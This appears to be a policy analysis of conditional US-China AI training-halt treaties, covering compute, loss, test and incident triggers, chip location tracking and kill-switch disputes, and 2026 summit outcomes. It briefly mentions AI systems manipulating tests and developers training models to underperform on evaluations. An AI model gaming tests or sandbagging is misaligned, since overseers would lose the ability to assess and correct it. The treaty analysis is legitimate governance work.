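1. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set a threshold of training computation and revise it over time. Crossing it brings oversight but does not stop the run.
2. The institutes or other public bodies test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development. They can examine some or all of its inner workings as well as its answers.
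3. If the institutes determine that a model poses "unacceptable risk", through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the states must pause its development.

The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and it makes no exception for an international laboratory.

It does not define "unacceptable risk". The article in Time suggested that developers show a risk of losing control below 0.002% a year, or 1 in 50,000, which it described as the limit society accepts for nuclear reactors. Scholefield and colleagues cite an American goal for damage to a reactor's core of 1 in 10,000, which is five times as high. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, but nobody has comparable data on AI escaping control, and Britain's institute has said that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. Any such figure for an AI model would therefore rest heavily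 on judgement.

The wording is also unclear about what happens if an institute cannot tell whether a model poses an unacceptable risk. The institutes "should be convinced" that it does not, which suggests that training should stop. But states have to pause the model only if the institutes determine that it does, which lets training continue. Given the state of testing, an inconclusive result could be the most common one.

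The treaty also does not say how the institutes would decide together. Scholefield and colleagues expect that each institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, and that the others would have to accept its results. The American institute would then decide whether American training stopped. That institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the framework the White House agreed with AI companies in August for reviewing frontier models is voluntary and unpublished. Without seeing the rules, Beijing could hardly rely on the American test results.

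The two versions also differ in how much training a finding would stop. Under the 2024 version, signatories would halt all potentially unsafe training, whereas the 2025 version would pause only the model that failed. Pausing one model lets competitors overtake it, so the developer's government has a strong reason to dispute the finding. A general halt removes that disadvantage but gives every government with a large training run under way a reason to dispute findings about other countries' models.

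### Computation as a trigger

Computation is the easiest trigger to check, because a developer can estimate it before a run begins and inspectors can compare the estimate with the hardware. Choosing the threshold is harder. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set it anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act also imposes extra duties at 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶. GPT-6 Astra's training run was about ten times the highest of these thresholds and a million times the lowest.

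Governments could also dispute what counts toward a threshold. Researchers disagree over whether to include post-training and the computation a model uses when it runs. If a treaty limited only pretraining, a developer could shift its effort to post-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, although the two had roughly the same pretraining results. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers.

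Better training methods weaken any fixed threshold, so one proposal has states review the threshold at least once a year, and another recommends a review every couple of months. If each revision needed a vote, a state could loosen the treaty by blocking revisions. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty avoids this by leaving revisions to the institutes.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes restricting any general model with more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more than 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or abilities expected to exceed those of GPT-4. The last test could cover an efficient model that stayed below the other two thresholds, but someone would have to predict the model's abilities before training.

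In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. If p were always 1/4, the loss would be about 1.39. Unlike the amount of computation used in training (FLOP), loss reflects better methods as well as more hardware. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss on OpenAI's test data fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

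Loss still does not capture gains from post-training, as Kaplan (2026) points out for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, models that anyone can download still improved at the same loss, about 52% as fast as the best downloadable models. If that held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

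Comparing developers would also be difficult because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, models divide text into different units and learn from different data. A developer could also make a model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and could stay within the limit.

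### Test results as a trigger

Tests check directly whether a model can do dangerous things, such as carry out cyberattacks, help make weapons, deceive people or copy itself to other computers. But small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's score, and testers cannot foresee every dangerous use. A developer could therefore argue that a test exaggerated the danger, while a rival government could argue that the testers had not tried hard enough to find it.

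Scholefield and colleagues discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model's failure on a test is more informative than its success. A model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, but one that answers them well may still be of little practical use to a beginner. Righetti suggests first identifying evidence that would persuade policymakers to stop training, then designing tests to produce it. One such test is a randomised trial of whether access to a model lets non-experts do the work.

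Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who drafted another treaty proposal, would instead require developers to prove that a model is safe. Ideally, the proof would explain how the model reaches its conclusions, but they concede that nobody can do this yet and would accept broader risk assessments. Their rule would stop many harmless runs, while Righetti's approach would let a dangerous run continue until the evidence was strong.

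A test score that only a worrying model could reach one year may be routine the next, so the institutes would have to keep replacing the tests and agreeing on new pass marks. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, or it could submit an earlier copy of the model.

A state could protect its developers by restricting inspectors' access. According to Chatham House, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. This would rule out the treaty's most thorough tests if foreigners ran them. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that states can already steal most of these secrets, so admitting inspectors would give away little. That may be right, but a government can tolerate some espionage and still refuse to admit a rival's inspectors.

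### Incidents as a trigger

Incidents are evidence of what AI has done outside tests. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including stolen weights and loss of control, New York allows about 72 hours to report incidents, and China requires rapid reports of serious ones, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. A treaty could build on these reporting rules, but they don't require a halt. The alert system Lim and Kok described would also only notify the other government.

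Governments may agree that an incident happened but disagree over its cause. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it can be unclear whether to blame the AI system, its user, its owner or its maker. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A treaty that halted training after any incident would have been triggered about once a day, so a treaty would need to set a minimum severity, perhaps measured in deaths or financial losses.

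A developer could hide an incident, and a state that wanted to stop a rival could stage one with the rival's model. Incidents also come late, because they involve models already in use, and a more capable successor may by then be halfway through training. Their main advantage as triggers is political. Chatham House thinks durable rules for AI may emerge only from a crisis, and Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report incidents partly because concrete harm could build support for a treaty.

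### A pact with shared warning signs

Waiting for a crisis would be a mistake, according to Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow, used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. Wagman's proposal of September 2026 would have the two countries agree on early warning signs, and on which development steps to slow or pause when the signs appear. The signs could include:

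- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI to manipulate tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- practices that make it much harder for people to see what autonomous systems are doing

Training would halt when the signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. Acting on these signs would give governments more time than waiting to test the finished ability, but the evidence would be weaker. A jump in chip use, for example, might come from a dangerous new model or from more customers. The treaty would have to define "rapid", "sharp" and "unusual" in numbers, and measure the progress of safeguards the same way. The proposal does not say who would decide that a sign had appeared.

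Companies have begun to publish some of the data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Wagman points out that evaluators inside a company do not solve the problem between rival states, since Beijing would still not know whether an American laboratory was continuing training in secret.

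Choussat and Khoja propose placing American and Chinese inspectors in each other's laboratories, with read-only access to work logs, code and records of chip use. Both governments could then see the same information, though they might still disagree about what it meant. Suspicion is already high. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. Beijing might also see a danger sign as an attempt at containment if Americans had chosen it and a Chinese company was the first to trigger it.

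Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each country does better by complying.

### What would end a halt

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty specifies when a pause begins but not when it ends. Presumably training could resume once all the institutes were satisfied, so the one that took longest to satisfy would determine the length of the pause.

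Finke examined how states could write an ending into an agreement that caps training computation. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap, from a termination condition, which permanently ends the agreement. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed named a goal that would end the treaty once achieved. They mostly set time limits or included procedures for dissatisfied states to leave.

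States have two reasons to refuse an indefinite halt. Their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, so they will want a way out. A halt could also preserve the current ranking of states. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A cap on computation would still let models improve through better data and algorithms. That might make a cap easier for China to accept than a complete halt, but it would also make it less effective against the danger.

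If states signed a treaty with no terms for ending or leaving it, the halt could become permanent by default. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, such a treaty normally ends only when all its parties consent, and a party usually has no right to withdraw. A single state that benefited from the halt could therefore keep it in force. PauseAI accepts that a halt might be permanent. It would allow more powerful models only if their safety could be guaranteed, and says nobody should ever train them if that proves impossible.

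Finke graded seven approaches mainly by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states could verify them and how much freedom they leave each state, and gave less weight to precedent.

| What would relax the halt | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition in the treaty | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
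| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Conditions to be settled later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

The grade for an absence of incidents seems too high. As Finke acknowledges, a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and someone who wanted the halt to continue could stage an incident.

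Progress in safety is the only approach with a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. Testers once spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted the halt too early. Companies would also have a strong incentive to meet the wording of any condition without reducing the danger.

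Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the states could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire. The proposal is modelled on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which left specific limits to a later agreement, the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Under Finke's proposal, the limits would come first, and states would agree later on how to lift them.

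This plan reverses the default in treaty law. If extending the halt beyond five years requires every state's agreement, one state can end it by refusing. A state that wanted to resume training could reject every proposed condition and wait for the halt to expire. Companies that expected this could spend the last year preparing their next runs. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of states could approve the next phase, which would reduce any single state's power but leave open which states would belong to the subset.

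A state could also leave early, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justified it. Finke mainly has in mind a country outside the agreement that starts building a data centre able to match the members' runs. Developers have built a frontier facility in about four months, so a longer notice period could let the outsider catch up. Such clauses cause disputes. Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal.

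### One trial, two readings

Suppose the United States and China agree to halt any training run whose model at least doubles the success rate of non-experts at a set of laboratory tasks. The tasks are harmless but resemble steps in making a biological weapon. Midway through an American run, the American institute gives 100 volunteers access to the model and 100 others only the internet. Twenty-two people succeed in the first group, compared with 10 in the second.

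The model appears to have multiplied the success rate by 2.2, but because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.4. China and the United States both do the arithmetic correctly but disagree about whether the trigger has been met. China says it has, because the best estimate is above 2. The United States says the trial has not shown a doubling, because the true effect could be as low as 1.1.

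The institute could repeat the trial with more people. But if the success rates stayed at 22% and 10%, it would need about 5,300 volunteers in each group before the whole confidence interval for their ratio lay above 2, and the training run might be over by then.

Suppose training stops and the company adds safeguards. In a new trial, 14 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model and 10 of 100 succeed without it. The ratio is 1.4, with a confidence interval from about 0.7 to 3.0. Whether the company can resume training then depends on the treaty's wording.

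| Rule in the treaty | First trial (22 against 10) | Trial with safeguards (14 against 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Halt if the best estimate is 2 or more | Training stops | Training resumes |
| Halt only if the whole interval is above 2 | Training continues | No halt to lift |
| Allow training only if the whole interval is below 2 | Training stops | Training stays halted |

Agreeing on one of these rules beforehand would settle the statistical argument, but others would remain. The American institute could say that the tasks were much easier than making a weapon. China could say that the testers had not drawn out the model's full ability, though it could not check this without access to the model. The halt is automatic only after somebody declares that the trigger has been met, so the governments would argue about the trial instead of about whether to stop, much as Russia disputed the notification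 that began the snapback against Iran.

The power to declare the result therefore matters as much as a vote on the halt. If the American institute decides alone, the US government can keep the run going. If both institutes must agree, either can block the halt. If either institute can declare the result alone, China can stop an American run by reading a doubtful result strictly. The two governments could give the decision to a panel of scientists from other countries and fix the tasks, the number of volunteers and the statistical rule before the trial. The company would then know exactly which tasks its model had to fail to avoid a halt, so the panel would have to keep the individual tasks secret, even from the company's own government.

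## Nvidia's H20 chips and the fear of foreign off switches

Most designs for a shared halt would require governments to accept chips that other countries could monitor or lock. China's treatment of the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export limits, is some evidence of how they might react. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over fears that someone could track the chip and turn it off from abroad. Nobody has published evidence of such a switch. The American bill that helped prompt the complaint would have required chips to report their location, a much weaker power than disabling them.

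### A bill to track exported chips

The United States restricts sales of its best AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions. U.S. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* on 8 May 2025 to make smuggling easier to detect. Within 180 days of its passage, the bill would have required any advanced AI chip to have a way to verify its location before a company could export it. Exporters would also have had to report credible signs that someone had moved a chip, diverted it to another user or tampered with it.

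One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a trusted server and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 0.32 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 32 kilometres (about 20 miles) of the server. That is the best accuracy available, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method can show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than China, but it cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart or show who is using the chip over the internet. A well-resourced adversary might also fake the result, for example by stealing the chip's secret key and answering from a machine near the server.

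An exporter can learn from a location check that a chip has been smuggled to China, but the check can't stop the chip from working. Disabling the chip would require circuits or firmware that shut it down on a remote command or lock it when a permission expires.

The Senate bill required no such feature, but it would have let the Commerce Department require one later without a new vote in Congress. The department would have had a year to study further mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If it judged any of them appropriate, it would have had to require them on exported chips within another two years.

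That spring, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who later co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, wanted chips to include tracking functions. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a lawmaker's proposal from those months that combined location checks with "boot restrictions", which can prevent a chip from starting.

### The summons of July 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025. About two weeks earlier, Nvidia had announced that Washington would let it resume sales of the H20, which had needed an export licence since April. A week before the summons, President Trump's AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) mentions the plan and Foster's proposal as context.

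Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator's statement referred to the American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions. According to TRT World, the regulator also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown. The statement did not name the experts or describe how the technology worked.

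The regulator required Nvidia to explain the alleged "back doors" (hidden ways into the chip) and supply documents, citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, so it did not amount to a finding against the company.

American researchers had discussed remote control of chips. Petrie, for example, had thought that a firmware update could probably add operating licences to Nvidia's H100. This suggests what Nvidia might be able to add, but it does not show whether the H20 contained a hidden switch. A Chinese buyer still had reason to worry that an unlocked chip could be locked later, because the seller writes the firmware and a future American law could change what the seller puts in it.

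### Nvidia's case against kill switches

On the evening of the summons, Nvidia told a Chinese newspaper that its chips had no back doors and let nobody access or control them remotely. It published a longer denial in August. The company had a commercial interest in making both statements, but nobody has produced a technical finding that contradicts them.

In its August statement, Nvidia also argued against adding such controls in future, comparing them to the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted conversations, but the government kept copies of the keys so that it could listen in. Researchers found flaws in the design, and customers did not want a product with a government back door.

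The comparison supports part of Nvidia's case. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. If owners similarly found a way to bypass an off switch, the government would have damaged trust in the product for little benefit. But Blaze's flaw did not let hostile outsiders take over other people's devices, which is the danger Nvidia emphasises most.

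Nvidia accepted that phone owners like being able to find or erase a lost phone, but said those functions are optional and controlled by the owner. A kill switch would work against the owner. This objection applies to any halt on AI training enforced through hardware, because the chip's lock has to work even when the owner wants to keep training.

Sharing the signing key among several states would partly answer Nvidia's objection that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. But a flaw in the circuit that checks the signatures would still affect every chip built with it.

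### What happened to H20 sales

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025, when the American licence requirement took effect. In November its finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that H20 sales in the latest quarter had been about $50 million. She said large orders had not come in because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China.

The summons was probably only part of the reason. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from buying the chip, according to press reports in August 2025. That same month, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Beijing also wanted to build up its own chip industry, so a security warning would have been useful to it whether or not it believed the warning.

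Chinese companies seem to have been less worried than their regulator. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, although it had stopped selling the more powerful H200 there and told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. The buyers evidently think the computing power is worth the risk.

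### How the bill moved away from off switches

The Chip Security Act became milder as it moved through Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, already counted periodic audits and company certifications as security mechanisms, alongside location signals. Beijing's complaint cannot have caused that change, because the draft predates the summons by two weeks.

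The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the bill on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case gave the bill new urgency. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that Congress needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

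The revised text doubled the main deadline to one year and let the Commerce Department choose among audits, attestations and location signals. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the work would require the equivalent of ten full-time officials and cost $12 million up to 2031. A system for controlling chips around the world would need far more staff than this small office for checking exports.

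In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding a version of the bill to the annual defence bill. His proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), explicitly addressed the fear of off switches.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Huizenga amendment, June 2026 | Chinese regulator's allegation, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out where a chip is | Location check on every exported chip | Audits, attestations or location signals | Nvidia's chips can already be tracked |
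| Disabling a chip | Study it, then require it if appropriate | No instruction to require a kill switch | Nvidia's chips can already be shut down remotely |
| Chips inside the United States | Not covered | Expressly exempt | Not mentioned |

The amendment says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a permitted area.) It also drops the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. But it does not forbid the department from requiring a kill switch, and the same clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so a Chinese lawyer could fairly argue that the department might still require one.

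The exemption for chips in the United States matters more for a multilateral halt. American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and much of it is in the United States. The amendment would let Washington keep a record of where exported chips were and who was using them, but it would give no other government similar information about American data centres. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Because the record would exclude chips in the United States, it would help verify other countries' compliance but not America's.

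Rehman also criticises the March text for requiring only "periodic" inspections. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move chips in or out beforehand. Stronger mechanisms could take four years, because the department would have two years to study them and two more to require them.

### Whether tracking was feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the group's president, John Neuffer, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine global trust in American chips. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* shares the concern about trust but does not dispute the technology. It argues that companies may have good commercial reasons to check where their chips are, but that a government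 mandate would look like growing American control over everything built on them.

Six other companies disagreed, telling congressional leaders that stronger checks would speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Their argument depends on American regulators being the obstacle to a sale, so it does not address a foreign government's fear of the checks themselves.

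Foster later said that Nvidia had privately been less doubtful than its trade group. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview with MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives responded to the bill's requirements by saying, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation, so the only evidence is Foster's word. Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software in December 2025 and now uses it to check locations.

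Foster's account concerns only tracking, but Foster also plans a stricter bill for 2027. It would require an advanced GPU to have an operating licence, which would be verified before the GPU could connect. If the United States alone issued the licences, it would have the power that the Chinese regulator alleged in 2025.

### The allegations of November 2026

In July 2026 the managers of the Senate's defence bill planned to include the Chip Security Act and two other measures against China, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The other two are the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

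The measures gained support in November for a reason unrelated to whether Nvidia's chips contain a back door. News reports said that Huang had had a relationship with a technology executive whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese spy. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the news made Congress more likely to act (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Huang resigned and the board reinstated him 11 days later. The technology executive's former employer is under American investigation for smuggling GPUs into China.

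Voltgrid News notes that when Nvidia made its announcement about Fleet Intelligence on 30 November, it did not say when foreign cloud companies would have to start using the software, what would happen to a customer that refused, or whether American regulators would receive the data outside formal audits. The last question would concern a foreign government most.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to add all three measures to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the Chip Security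 Act aims to tag each chip "so we can tell what country it goes to".

Congress had not released the final text by 4 December. It could become law within weeks, but it is still unknown whether the final version will keep the clause about kill switches.

### Aircraft, buses and office software

Governments and companies had similar fears about other imported technology in 2025. Three cases show how differently suspicion and proven capability can be related.

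In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week. European politicians began to ask whether Washington could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to their countries. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that the aircraft has no kill switch. Belgian and Swiss officials also said that nobody could control it remotely, and no public evidence contradicts these statements.

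Washington can still make the aircraft much less useful, because most foreign operators depend on the United States for software updates, spare parts and the data files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars. The United States has already shown that it will use its position as supplier, expelling Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system and keeping the F-35s Turkey had ordered. Cutting off supplies would ground a fleet over weeks or months instead of instantly, but a government planning for a long crisis might worry about it almost as much.

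In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo region, tested two electric buses in a disused mine to isolate them from outside signals. One was made by the Chinese company Yutong and the other by the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong's mobile network connection to its bus, used to update software and diagnose faults, gave it access to the battery and power controls, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air.

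Ruter found a capability but no sign that Yutong had misused it or planned to. The connection had an ordinary purpose, since manufacturers of many modern vehicles update them remotely. Ruter could also easily isolate the bus from the network, and it planned stricter purchasing rules and its own firewalls. By running its own test, the buyer had narrowed a vague fear about Chinese buses to a specific fault that engineers could manage.

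Microsoft has cut off a foreign customer without needing a hidden switch, because the services ran on Microsoft's own computers. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the refiner. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

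Microsoft's dispute with the International Criminal Court is less clear. The Associated Press reported that the court's prosecutor lost access to a Microsoft email account after American sanctions in 2025, but Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. Both statements may be true if only one account was involved. European governments still treated the case as a warning.

The suppliers of the F-35 and the bus had power over them through maintenance, while Microsoft's power came from hosting. The owner of an AI chip in a Chinese data centre can run it without a connection to Nvidia, so Nvidia could not simply withdraw it as Microsoft withdrew email. But the owner may need Nvidia's firmware to repair a fault, and an update could add a new restriction. Beijing's claim about the H20 is weaker than Ruter's finding about the bus because no inspector has published a test showing how the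 shutdown would work.

### What would reduce the distrust

#### Open designs

A chip designer could publish its design, as the flexHEG proposal recommends, so that foreign engineers could check it for hidden switches. Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence as open-source software, but customers cannot read all the firmware beneath it, and the company would be reluctant to show competitors its chip designs.

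A published design also proves little unless buyers can confirm that the product matches it. Britain had this problem with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, England, supervised by British intelligence officials, examined the code in Huawei's equipment. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance that the equipment posed no risk to national security, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. Comparing a design with a finished chip is harder still, because engineers have to destroy the chip to examine its layers.

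#### Joint inspection of manufacture

Inspectors from the buyer's country could watch the factory and take finished chips away to test. As with flexHEG devices, testing a random sample would probably catch widespread tampering.

Sampling works only if the altered chips differ from the others and inspectors can recognise the difference. If the switch is part of the common design, all the chips match, so comparing them won't reveal it. An update could add a switch after the inspection. Chinese inspectors would also need access to factories in Taiwan to check products that the United States may forbid their country to buy.

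#### Keys held by the buyer's own state

A chip could be built to stay unlocked as long as the buyer's own government signed its licence. This would remove the fear of a foreign off switch, but it would also prevent other states from halting the owner's training. The licence could instead require signatures from any three of five states, with the buyer's government as one of the five. The chip would then stop working if three of the other four refused to sign, so a state with few allies would still have good reason to fear a shutdown.

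Governments could use their keys only to approve firmware changes. A chip would install an update only if both the manufacturer and the buyer's government had signed it, so Washington could not add a new restriction to chips already in China without Beijing's consent. This would still allow a lock that both had agreed on earlier. But Beijing could also refuse an update that repaired the lock, and routine security fixes would have to wait for both signatures. Buyers would still have to trust the company that built the circuit that checks the signatures.

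#### Domestic chips

The H20 dispute gave Beijing another reason to want domestic chips, since a state that makes its own need not fear a foreign supplier. But Chinese factories still rely on foreign machines. Faisal reports that ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and under the MATCH Act the company would need American permission to service restricted machines there. By making its own chips, China would replace a possible off switch in each chip with a proven dependence on foreign maintenance, like that of countries that fly the F-35.

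Chinese-made chips also make a shared halt harder to enforce, because locks in American chips cannot stop training on Chinese ones. The Huizenga amendment addresses a related problem by letting the Commerce Department waive its rules if foreign chips without such mechanisms threaten American sales. A treaty would have to put its mechanisms in both countries' chips, and American inspectors would then have to decide whether to trust a Chinese-made chip's report that it was idle.

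## What governments accepted and refused in 2026

Beijing's complaint about Nvidia's H20 chip concerned a switch that only Americans would control. A treaty could instead give each country a key to the other's data centres. In 2026 the American and Chinese presidents discussed AI at three summits. They agreed to hold regular talks and warn each other about AI incidents, but neither gave the other any power over its training runs. Earlier treaties suggest that a great power will accept inspectors and limits set in advance more readily than it will give a rival a case-by-case veto.

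### Three summits

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University (2026) judged that the meeting helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the United States and China. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new consultation channels as uncertain.

The United States and China agreed on more in September, when Xi Jinping visited Washington. Shortly before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The presidents then agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, both of which appear in the official Chinese list of results, *China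 and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026). The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. The list does not include a limit on training, a pause or inspections.

The American version is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which match closely except in what they call the technology. The Chinese list calls it AI throughout, while the White House called it "super intelligence", which Trump prefers, and said both sides had agreed to use that term.

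The American and Chinese accounts of the third summit, held in Shenzhen on 19 November, differed on substance. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a military agreement, but reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

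| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (Washington) | Next exchange by November | Next exchange in November |
| Incident channel (Washington) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling AI "super intelligence" (Washington) | Agreed | Not mentioned |
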